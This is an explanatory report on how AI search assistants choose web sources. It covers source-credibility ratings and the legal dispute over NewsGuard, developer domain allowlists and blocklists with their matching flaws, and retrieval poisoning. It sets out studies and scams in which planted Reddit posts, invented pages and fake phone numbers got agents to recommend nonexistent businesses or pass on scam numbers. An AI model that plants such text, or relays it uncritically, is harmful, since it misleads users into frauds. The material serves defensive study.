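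The two tests measured different things. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was known to have spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person who wanted help spreading them. Its 33% therefore better reflects how chatbots handle hostile questions than how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues counted only about 130 citations of disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine. Roughly three-quarters of these, or about 0.3% of the study's 28,698 citations, were linked to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

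A propagandist can also look for a data void and fill it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a site that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, none with a named author. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars for it from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Even if such campaigns rarely affect answers to common questions, they could supply most of the available text on a narrow one.

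### Objections to rating sites

Ratings cover a small part of the web. NewsGuard covers more than 7,500 sites, which account for about 95% of the news shared online in the US, the UK, Germany, France and Italy, according to Microsoft's guide to a search tool for schools. Media Bias/Fact Check had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, and Ad Fontes Media's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* gives that company's total as more than 14,600. By comparison, the AI citations that Yang studied led to 83,533 different domains in seven weeks.

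Credibility ratings probably cover local and non-English sources least, although that is where they are needed most. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that its bias scale is still designed mainly for American politics. In Vykopal and colleagues' audit, three of the four assistants had their lowest share of credible sources on local claims, which often circulate in languages other than English.

A filter must also either remove unrated sites, which excludes the little-known specialist (Page D), or let them through, which admits a new site like the Kalamazoo Beacon. Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is launching a news chatbot that uses only sources it rates as reliable. That seems workable for national news, but such a chatbot would have little information about a rare insect.

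One score for a whole site is also too coarse if its sports pages are accurate and its health pages are not. Ad Fontes Media deals with this by rating individual articles and shows, then combining the results into a score for the source. A search service could in principle use the article scores, but analysts can rate only a sample of what a large publisher produces. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms where users publish with little vetting, so its scores wouldn't help with the planted comment in the Reddit thread (Page C).

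The fiercest objection to source ratings is that they are politically biased. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources as having low credibility, and critics cite this gap as evidence. Media Bias/Fact Check replies that people submit more right-wing sites for review, and that right-wing networks have created over a thousand sites that imitate local news.

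The number of submissions can explain only part of the gap. Right-leaning sources outnumber left-leaning ones by about 1.3 to 1 in the database as a whole, but by 2.3 to 1 among low-credibility sources. The rest of the gap could come from real differences in conduct, the raters' own views, or both, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

NewsGuard responds to the charge of bias by saying that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. It also contacts publishers before giving them a failing mark and prints their comments. This response is strong for criteria that anyone can check, such as naming the owner, but less complete for the two criteria that are together worth 40 points, because a rater has to decide which false claims are serious enough to count.

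In the US, the dispute has led to a lawsuit. In a November 2024 letter to technology companies, Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, including the identities of everyone it had rated since 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism.

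The FTC rejected that argument in its own ruling on the demand. It found that NewsGuard had not shown a retaliatory act serious enough to deter speech, or that NewsGuard's speech had caused the investigation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and of giving major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, after a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement stops them from directing clients' money according to judgments of accuracy or journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks them to. An earlier order had imposed essentially the same conditions on Omnicom, another advertising group. NewsGuard argued that the settlement harmed it further, because the FTC was working to stop NewsGuard from selling its services to advertising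 agencies. A federal judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed.

Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm. They don't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The FTC's orders apply to advertising agencies, so AI companies can still use NewsGuard's ratings in search, though some may now hesitate to.

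## Lists of allowed and blocked domains set by developers

A developer who builds a product on an AI model can filter search results without relying on anyone's ratings. The developer gives the search tool either a blocklist of sites to exclude or an allowlist of the only sites that may supply results. The tool checks each page's address against the list but not the page's content, so the quality of the filtering depends on how well the developer knows the listed sites.

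### What developers can set

OpenAI lets developers list up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. The filter works only in the Responses API, the interface OpenAI recommends for new products. Products that still search through the older Chat Completions interface have no domain filter.

Claude's search tool accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked domains, but a request that contains both returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. Anthropic also warns that a search request can fail if a long list makes it too large.

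Developers who ground Gemini in Google Search can exclude up to 2,000 domains by default but can't supply an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*. For an allowlist, they can switch to another company's search service within Google's platform, such as Exa. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* describes settings for both allowed and blocked domains.

Parallel, an independent company that sells web search to AI developers, accepts up to 200 entries across the allowed and blocked lists in its *Source Policy*. An entry can be a domain ending such as .gov. TanStack, which publishes tools for building AI products, documents a limit of 20 entries for Perplexity's search service.

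| Service | Lists | Maximum entries | Accepts paths | Accepts endings such as .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | allowed or blocked | 100 | not documented | not documented |
| Anthropic | allowed or blocked | no stated number | in searches only | not documented |
| Google Search grounding | blocked only | 2,000 by default | not documented | not documented |
| Parallel | allowed, blocked or both | 200 in total | yes, except in its "turbo" mode | yes |
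| Perplexity | allowed or blocked | 20 | yes | yes |

One domain ending can replace thousands of entries. The ending .gov is useful because only US government bodies can register .gov names. Anyone can register a .org name, so an allowlist that includes .org could let in the polished site with false stories (Page E). An allowlist with only .gov would exclude the World Health Organization and Britain's National Health Service.

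Google also sells access to a narrower index for customers in finance, health care and the public sector. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes it as a subset of Google Search, selected automatically to suit those industries. Google updates fast-changing pages in it every six hours and the whole index every 24 hours. Developers can exclude up to 2,000 more domains by default, according to Google Cloud.

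The main advantage of this index is privacy, because the service stores no customer data, whereas ordinary grounding keeps logs for up to three days. Google doesn't claim that the pages in the index are more accurate, and it advises customers who don't need this privacy to use ordinary grounding, which has a broader and fresher index. A hospital could reasonably choose the narrower index to protect its patients' questions, but it couldn't limit the answers to sites it had picked.

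### How an entry matches an address

OpenAI, Anthropic and Parallel all extend a domain to its subdomains, so `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com`. On Anthropic's and Parallel's services, `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain, not `example.com` or `api.example.com`. Parallel drops a leading "www.", however, so `www.example.com` covers the whole site. Anthropic's rules include no such exception.

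Adding a path to an entry limits it to part of a site. In searches, Anthropic matches the entry `example.com/blog` with `example.com/blog/post-1`. Parallel compares whole path segments, so the same entry covers `/blog/post` but not `/blogroll`. It also treats capital and small letters as different.

Anthropic explains that in Claude's tool for opening pages, unlike in its search tool, an entry with a path never matches any address. If a developer blocks `example.com/forum`, Claude's searches will leave out the forum, but Claude can still open a forum page whose address has come up in the conversation. If the developer puts that entry on an allowlist instead, Claude can't open the forum pages it was meant to permit.

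Two different web addresses can look identical. Anthropic's example is "amazon.com" written with the Cyrillic letter "а" in place of the Latin "a". A blocklist entry for the real name wouldn't stop the imitation, because a computer treats the two letters as different characters. An allowlist with the real name would keep the imitation out, unless the developer had copied the wrong address into the list. Anthropic recommends using only basic Latin characters where possible and checking lists regularly for odd ones.

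The software also has to compare the whole domain name. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6486* describes a flaw, now fixed, in Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, which checked only the start of an address. The address `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, which belongs to the owner of `example.com`, could therefore pass as the trusted site `modelcontextprotocol.io`.

### Sites the developer has never heard of

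A blocklist lets in every site the developer doesn't know about, so bad pages may get through. An allowlist keeps all of those sites out, along with any good pages they have.

Blocklists are also easier to evade than allowlists. A scammer can get around a blocklist by buying a new domain for a few dollars, but getting past an allowlist means putting text on one of the listed sites, which is usually harder. The lists are tiny compared with the web, too. OpenAI's 100 entries would equal 0.12% of the number of domains that Yang found in AI citations, and Google's 2,000 would equal 2.4%. A blocklist therefore works much better against a few known problems, such as a competitor's site or a forum full of spam, than against fraud in general.

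### OpenAI's medical example

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample search about using semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, to treat diabetes. The code allows five domains:

- `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, a US government index of medical papers
- `clinicaltrials.gov`, a US government register of clinical trials
- `www.who.int`, the World Health Organization
- `www.cdc.gov`, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)
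- `www.fda.gov`, the US Food and Drug Administration

The same code also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, although OpenAI's text describes the allowlist and blocklist as alternatives. If both apply, blocking these three domains has no effect, because the allowlist already excludes them. Combining the lists is more useful for blocking part of an allowed site. For example, Parallel lets a developer allow a site but block its archive.

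The six test pages would fare very differently under each list on its own:

| Page | With the five allowed domains | With only the three blocked domains |
|---|---|---|
| A, clinic's page on contraception | removed | passes |
| B, fake shop | removed | passes |
| C, Reddit thread with a planted comment | removed | removed |
| D, little-known specialist | removed | passes |
| E, polished site with false stories | removed | passes |
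| F, good article with hidden instructions | passes only if its site is one of the five | passes |

The allowlist removes all the bad pages except possibly Page F, but it also removes both accurate, harmless pages, A and D. This hardly matters for the semaglutide question, because the five allowed sites cover it well. But if a patient asked for a local clinic's opening hours, the same list would remove the only page with the answer.

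The five sites on the list also publish different kinds of content. The FDA publishes its own decisions, but PubMed indexes papers by many thousands of researchers, some of whom contradict each other. Study sponsors write their own entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. A model that treats everything from these sites as equally established could still give bad medical advice.

### How reliably the filters work

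In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains had appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or 6%. The developer was using GPT-5.4 mini, with fewer than 100 blocked domains in the correct format. The number of affected tests ranged from 5 to 65 across runs. If every run contained the same 213 tests, that is 2% to 31%, too wide a range for chance alone.

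Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer later repeated the workflow two or three times without seeing it again. Nobody in the thread established a cause. The person who replied did confirm a smaller fault in OpenAI's Python library, which leaves `blocked_domains` out of its definition of the search tool even though the service accepts it. OpenAI mentions a similar omission in a comment in its TypeScript example. The fault in the Python library doesn't obviously explain the leak, because the filter seemed to work in most of the tests.

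This is one user's report, so it is weak evidence of how often such leaks occur. A blocked site may also appear in the list of sources without having affected the answer. But OpenAI describes that list as the addresses the model consulted, so a developer who blocks a site for legal reasons couldn't simply ignore its appearance there.

In *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, another developer, rhyannonjoy, describes a different problem with the older models GPT-4o and GPT-5. An allowlist worked once in an earlier version of the search tool, but every request with a filter returned an error in the current version. No blocklist worked in either version. An error is safer than a leak because the developer notices it. To catch silent leaks, a developer can request OpenAI's full list of sources and compare it with the blocklist before showing the answer.

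A list can work as designed but cover less than its owner expects. Anthropic lets organisations set a list of allowed network hosts, which applies when Claude fetches a page or runs commands but not when it searches the web.

In a search tool documented by LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, the model itself chooses the allowed domains. If a user asks about Apple's iPhones, for example, the model should pick `apple.com`. This can improve the results, but it is a poor safeguard because the model can choose the wrong site or leave the list empty.

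### Bad pages on allowed domains

An allowlist relies on the same weak assumption as a domain authority score, that a site's owner controls everything under its name.

A developer of a shopping assistant might allow Reddit because people there give honest opinions, but the public can post there, so the planted comment in Page C would also reach the model. The developer could exclude every site that accepts public posts, but that would exclude the honest opinions too.

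Other sites host files for millions of unrelated people. A developer who allows `github.com` so that the assistant can read one programming language's documentation also lets in everyone else's projects. Where the search service accepts paths, `github.com/python` would limit the results to the Python organisation's projects, though strangers can still post on those projects' discussion pages.

A trusted address can also redirect to another site, so a tool that checks only the first domain may open a page the developer never allowed. This is one reason OpenAI considers lists of allowed domains insufficient for its own link checks.

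Attackers can take control of part of a government agency's domain. In February 2025, Infoblox, a network security company, found hijacked pages in Google's results under `ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov`. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* explains that this can happen when an organisation stops using a cloud service but leaves a subdomain pointing to it. Attackers then claim the abandoned cloud address and control what appears on the subdomain. They used the main site's reputation to promote fake antivirus pages, malware and other scams. Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023* lists `alabama.gov`, `berkeley.edu` and `ucl.ac.uk` among the other targets, so an allowlist of .gov and .edu sites would have included some of the hijacked pages.

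The exact form of an entry can determine whether such a page gets through. An entry for `cdc.gov` covers the hijacked subdomain. OpenAI's example uses `www.cdc.gov`, which would exclude that subdomain under Anthropic's matching rules but include it under Parallel's.

### Lost coverage, stale lists and empty results

Parallel sells these filters but advises developers to use them only when necessary, because they "can significantly reduce result quality". It recommends an allowlist mainly for answers that must come from particular sources, for instance to comply with regulations.

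It can be hard to foresee which useful pages a list of allowed domains will exclude. OpenAI's example list allows PubMed's subdomain, which mostly shows summaries of papers, but not PubMed Central's (`pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`), which has the free full texts. The model may therefore read a study's summary without the details of its methods or side effects.

Lists also go out of date. A health agency may move its guidance to a new domain that isn't on the allowlist. If the agency lets the old domain lapse, someone else can register it, and the allowlist will still admit their pages. Path entries probably break more often than domain entries, because a site can reorganise its pages without changing its domain. Someone has to keep checking every entry, so longer lists take more work to maintain.

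When no listed site answers the question, Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list of results, not an error. Google Cloud notes that Gemini may answer without web sources when the available ones aren't relevant enough. A strict allowlist can therefore leave a model to answer from memory, which the list doesn't filter. Users who know that a product relies on approved medical sites may wrongly assume that such an answer came from those sites.

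Parallel suggests asking the search service to favour certain sources, with an instruction such as "prefer official documentation", instead of excluding other sites. The search can then still use the rest of the web when official sites have no answer, but it can also return bad pages. Favouring sources seems the better choice for a general assistant, but a hospital may well prefer no answer to one from an unknown site, as long as its product tells the patient when the search has found nothing.

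## False and promotional text planted for AI search to find

An allowlist that includes Reddit also lets in whatever strangers post there, and some of them post text specifically for AI models to find. Retrieval poisoning means placing false or promotional text where a search-using model will fetch it, without changing the model or its training. The text may be a forum comment, a Wikipedia edit or a whole website. Unlike the hidden instructions on Page F, it looks like ordinary evidence.

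### Spam, marketing, error and training data

Ordinary search spam often uses repeated keywords or bought links to raise a page's ranking so that people click on it. These tricks seem to work poorly on AI search. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam. But text written specifically for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Netcraft doesn't give the original rate, so the doubled rate may still be low.

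In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) compared pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with relevant pages it had missed. Pages that repeated keywords unnaturally had 63% lower odds of retrieval, while pages with statistics near the top had about twice the odds. Pages that clearly named their author or publisher had slightly lower odds. These are only correlations, but they give no sign that ChatGPT's search favors the openness that NewsGuard's raters look for.

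Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve and cite it. Much of it is open, as when a hotel adds clear prices and opening dates to its own website, hoping that ChatGPT will pick them up. Retrieval poisoning can use the same techniques.

Models also repeat false text that nobody planted for them. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, repeating an 11-year-old Reddit joke. In other cases, it is unclear whether the text was planted. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website nearly convinced him that he had missed something major in his reporting. The website was false, but that doesn't show that anyone built it to fool an AI model.

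Poisoning training data means placing text where companies collect material for future models. The effect may take months to appear, and it can persist after the original page is gone because the model has already been trained on the text. Retrieval poisoning, which plants text for AI search to find, can work within hours and stops once the text is gone from the search index and any stored copies.

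### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

People who study or police planted text disagree about what counts as manipulation. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on your perspective (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). A prankster and a marketer can indeed follow the same steps.

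Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, count an attack as successful whenever planted text gets a chosen product cited and mentioned. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, focus more on how people plant the text. They distinguish someone who registers an account and posts by hand from a commercial operator who adds fake engagement, which may break a site's rules. They say the weakness lies in AI products that repeatedly cite sites where almost anyone can publish.

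Most of the cases can be separated by asking whether the claim is true and whether the reader can tell who is making it. The hotel's prices pass both tests. The promotional comment in the Reddit thread (Page C) fails the second even if the product is excellent, because a seller is posing as a customer. A person reading the thread could check the account's history, but someone reading an AI answer based on it probably won't.

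### The few editable pages that agents keep finding

A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question and writes a cited report. An outsider can't know exactly what it will search for, which should make it harder to manipulate, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does.

They chose subjects where people often rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable. They then had GPT-5.1 rephrase the questions in many ways and randomly selected 11 topics with 176 questions. The topics included antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and how to cancel Xfinity internet service. The results therefore apply to searches for advice and shopping much more than to web searches in general.

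Three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google results and the model GPT-4o mini. User-generated content from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs they retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of that content for each agent.

For two commercial agents, the researchers could see only the pages cited, not all the pages read. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three citations in 176 reports). OpenAI's agent may have read more user-generated content than it cited.

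To find pages worth targeting, an attacker would look for those with high recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

A page's recurrence is the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieved it. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video had a recurrence of 1. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had an editable page that came up for two or more questions. For two of the agents, the exception was weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' pages may have dominated the results.

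### From a planted sentence to a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues used software that intercepted the three open agents' search results and added text praising an invented business, so they posted nothing on the live web. The added text had no effect unless the agent's own searches returned the chosen page. The researchers didn't attack the commercial agents because that would have required publishing false text where real people could find it, which they considered unethical.

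In the main test, researchers added about 13 words to the search snippet of one page per topic, the editable page that each agent retrieved most often. One addition praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist. Co-STORM's report on restaurants near Austin then described it as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

No report mentioned an invented name unless the agent had received the altered text. The chance of a mention is therefore

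Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure)

STORM received the altered text in 76.2% of its runs, and 48.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. The planted text therefore got the name into about 37% of all reports (0.762 × 0.486).

| Agent | Runs exposed | Mentions, among exposed reports | Mentions, among all reports | Citations of the altered page, among all reports |
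|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

Among exposed reports, 38–51% mentioned the invented name. Among all reports, 22–37% mentioned it and 34–61% cited the altered page. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes the 38–51% range as the share of generated reports that cited the planted text, but the introduction and results present it correctly.

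The formula can be this simple only because the test used invented names. An agent might recommend a real product without seeing the planted text, so a test with real products would have to subtract those mentions.

In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The researchers altered up to three pages per topic. The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but 30–53% of the reports exposed to it mentioned the invented name, as did 18–31% of all reports.

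Every STORM report exposed to an invented roadside assistance company mentioned the company, but no report exposed to an invented cryptocurrency mentioned the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there, and they changed their moderation. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from similar communities and tried to make it recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Exposure was 21.5%, and 46.5% of exposed reports mentioned the compound, so it appeared in 10% of all reports. This overall rate was lower than in the main test mostly because the agent found the altered pages less often. Exposure fell by almost two-thirds, but the agent was nearly as likely to repeat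 the planted text once it had received it.

These rates could be too high for today's assistants. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The researchers also chose their targets by watching the agents' searches, which an outsider usually can't do with a commercial product. In the snippet test, the planted words always appeared in the snippet, but a real commenter can't choose which words a search engine extracts. The test with whole threads avoids that problem. It put the planted text at the end, where an agent is most likely to miss it, but an attacker could use fake votes to move a comment higher.

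### Attempts to filter out planted text

Zhang and colleagues tested the bluntest defence on Co-STORM by removing all results from the eight platforms. This stops attacks that use those platforms, but Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

According to the abstract, dropping user-generated content "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the measured loss was tiny. Another model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed from each other fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that losing first-hand experience would hardly affect these measures. That is plausible, since a fluent report can score well without it, but it leaves unknown how much this defence reduces quality. Dropping Reddit might do no harm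 to a report on a drug's approved uses, but former customers may be the best source on how hard it is to cancel a subscription. The filter would also miss other sites that accept public posts, and pages that hackers have altered.

A more selective filter could look for unusual text by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a passage is to a language model. This can expose attacks that use garbled strings of words. But when the researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones of similar length, the planted ones were usually less surprising, because a model had written the additions in smooth prose. A filter that removed surprising text would therefore tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertisements. A filter that removed unsurprising text would also work poorly. Given one snippet of each kind, it would pick the planted one about 68% of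 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A language model could instead check each result for attempts to manipulate the agent. This would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it checked only user-generated content. The smaller increase seems modest for a medical or financial product. However, the researchers report no test of how many planted comments such a check would catch, so it remains only a possible defence.

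They also compared finished reports with the versions the agents wrote without planted text. The two versions were more alike than clean reports on different questions within the same topic, so an altered report wouldn't stand out. This similarity is expected, because both versions answer the same question. It also matters little in practice, since a company that had the clean version could use it instead.

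### Trials on the live web

Other researchers published invented material on the live web, and their results include many failures. Liu and colleagues first collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search products, six of them mainly for Chinese users. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites linked to frequently cited domains. Opening an account and posting were each of low or medium difficulty on 15 of those sites.

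In April 2026, they wrote 27 articles, three for each of nine publishing sites, and watched the ten products for a week. Each site's three articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on a topic people already discussed, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive details that would reveal whether an answer had used it.

| Subject | Products that cited an article | Answers with a citation, after the first one | Answers with the invented details, after the first citation |
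|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only products that cited an article on that subject, starting from the day each first cited one. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained its details.

The made-up concept got the most attention. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools for the English-language web had cited it: ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI search. Of the four, only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and it never repeated their details. In the product test, which an advertiser would care about most, none of the four cited the invented product, and DeepSeek cited nothing in any of the tests.

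The choice of site also mattered. In a separate test on obscure subjects, articles on sites that the AI products already cited often appeared sooner than matching articles on other sites. Articles on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations within a week, even after 40 posts.

The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and one AI product cited a post and repeated its details within an hour. This was one purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show that a vendor could promote an ordinary business as cheaply.

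Guerra and colleagues studied data voids, where reliable pages are scarce. They published one page for each of 56 invented claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a citation. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Phrasing the question sceptically lowered the success rate only slightly.

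Visibility to search engines made the biggest difference to whether false pages succeeded. The researchers put 20 pages on an established domain, submitted 21 pages on new domains to Google by hand, and left 15 pages on new domains for search engines to discover. The first two groups together succeeded in 42.3% of tests. If each page had the same number of tests, the remaining 15 must have had almost no success, because the successes in the first two groups are enough to account for the overall rate of 31%.

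The 31% applies to people who already have the invented claim in mind. The researchers assumed that these people had heard it from someone, perhaps on a forum, who urged them to look it up. The figure covers a parent who asks about a particular fake supplement, but not one who asks which supplements are safe for children.

A BBC technology reporter's trial in February 2026 also relied on a void, since few other pages rank journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He published a page on his own website that called him the best technology journalist at it, and Netcraft reports that several major search engines repeated the claim. His page may have succeeded where the 40 WordPress posts failed because his site was better established, which would fit the results on visibility.

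### Pranks and scams

The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, has about 46,000 followers who discuss or try to spread false text to AI systems. AdNews reports that one coordinated effort caused DuckDuckGo's AI summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. One post claimed that the vice president had infected him and was 205 years old. The summary repeated the claim about Trump's death but left out the absurd details that would have shown a person it was a joke. This case looks more like retrieval poisoning than the training-data poisoning that the group and some commentators describe, because the false answer appeared soon after the posts and seems to have disappeared after a correction.

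Reddit considers the group "clearly satire" and so took no action against it. Reddit does ban AI-generated posts meant to mislead people about real events or to pass as a human's. It says recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. These are Reddit's own figures, and they don't include the number of fakes it missed.

A criminal campaign known as Dark Sourcery plants fake customer-service numbers in posts on social media and on government and university websites. Thousands of new posts appear daily. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), someone who asks an assistant how to cancel a flight may get the number of a call centre that charges far more than the airline. Three Israeli security researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells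 Fargo. The scammers write the numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters, but AI models can still read them. Cached copies may still supply a number after a site removes the post.

Neither Google nor OpenAI accepted the researchers' report. Google said its reward programme for security flaws doesn't cover misleading AI answers, which is not a denial that the scam exists. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. That is a weak reason to dismiss it, since the same question normally brings in different pages each time and a scam can succeed without appearing in every answer. However, 374 is the number of brands attacked and doesn't show how often assistants gave out a fake number.

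In June 2026, Netcraft tested for a related kind of scam by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to large banks and retailers or find their websites. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links, which made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links. Perplexity had the most. The first link in one Copilot answer was a fake Wells Fargo login page.

Netcraft's rate of 1.7% is lower than in Podqi's test of shopping questions, where 4–15% of answers showed a risky site. Netcraft asked about some of the world's largest brands, whose official sites are easy to find, and counted only malicious links, whereas Podqi also counted sellers of knockoffs. Even so, 1.7% is high for a question as common as how to reach one's bank.

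Netcraft's counts can't establish its conclusion that criminals are using GEO to get into AI answers. A search tool might return a fake login page just because it resembles the real one. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* has better evidence of intent. It describes a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain that someone built to mislead AI coding assistants. Netcraft also found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on the documentation service GitBook, aimed at cryptocurrency users. It describes their language as suited to AI systems, but they could equally have been written for people.

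Security companies have a reason to make the threat sound large. Netcraft sells monitoring and removal of fake sites, and its report ends by advising brands to do both. Its counts are still useful because they include the total number of answers, which many warnings leave out. According to TechRadar, Microsoft has also warned that criminals are getting AI tools to recommend malicious sites, much as they used to push such sites up ordinary search results.

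### Whether more searches protect the agent

A deep-research agent might seem safer than a single search because it reads many sources. By this reasoning, its varied searches are unlikely to find any particular planted page, and if they do, the honest pages will outweigh it.

The first claim is wrong because extra searches can raise the chance of exposure but never lower it. Suppose that each search has a 10% chance of returning the planted page. If 12 searches are independent, the chance that at least one returns the page is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If all 12 always return the same pages, the chance stays at 10%.

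The second claim is partly right. In Liu and colleagues' trial, details from the opinion articles appeared in 3.5% of answers after the first citation, compared with 32.2% for the invented concept. The opinion topic already had plenty of other material, which probably diluted the planted articles. Guerra and colleagues' planted page about a heavily covered news story succeeded in only 11% of tests.

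But other sources offer much less protection when someone asks for recommendations. If ten pages list good Mexican restaurants and one of them adds Sol Azteca, the other nine leave it out but don't contradict it, and an agent compiling a full list may include every name it finds. In Zhang and colleagues' study, STORM retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with six for OmniThink, yet it mentioned the invented names more often, even among exposed reports. This suggests that reading more pages isn't enough protection. It doesn't prove that reading more does harm, because the agents differ in other ways, such as OmniThink's stricter selection of passages.

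Attackers can also fake diversity of sources. The $14 purchase put one invented topic on five sites, and the Dark Sourcery scammers post on many. An agent that counts websites would mistake one author's posts for independent agreement. It could instead require confirmation from a source that the public can't edit before recommending an unfamiliar business. That rule would have excluded Sol Azteca, but also some real restaurants that only their customers have written about.

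### The comment in the Reddit thread

Page C would get past nearly every filter that works on whole sites. A developer could stop it by blocking Reddit, but that would also remove the honest comments.

The planted comment's effect depends on how often search returns the thread and how often the model then repeats the comment. If the thread came up for 30% of questions about the product, and the model repeated the comment in 40% of those cases, the comment would influence 12% of answers. These numbers are invented, but a product comparison on a popular thread is close to the conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested. The risk seems lower with OpenAI's research agent, which cited user-generated content only three times, if its citations reflect what it reads.

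Posting the comment may be harder than the study assumes. Liu and colleagues found that Reddit is one of the harder sites for newcomers to post on, because communities often require a record of well-received posts and delete suspicious ones. But a patient marketer can build up such a record, and moderators can miss planted text for a long time. Zhang and colleagues mention one Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history over more than a decade before anyone noticed.

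A filter would have to judge a promotional comment planted in a Reddit thread separately from the rest of the thread, and there is little in the wording to show that it was planted. Reddit has better evidence, such as the account's other posts and whether several accounts promote the same product. An AI company that receives only the thread's text can't see most of that.

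## Web pages that give the model instructions

The comment planted in the Reddit thread (Page C) misleads a model with a false claim, as it would mislead a person. Other pages contain instructions written for the model itself, and a model that fetches such a page may carry them out as if the user had asked. Putting instructions in a page this way is called indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant.

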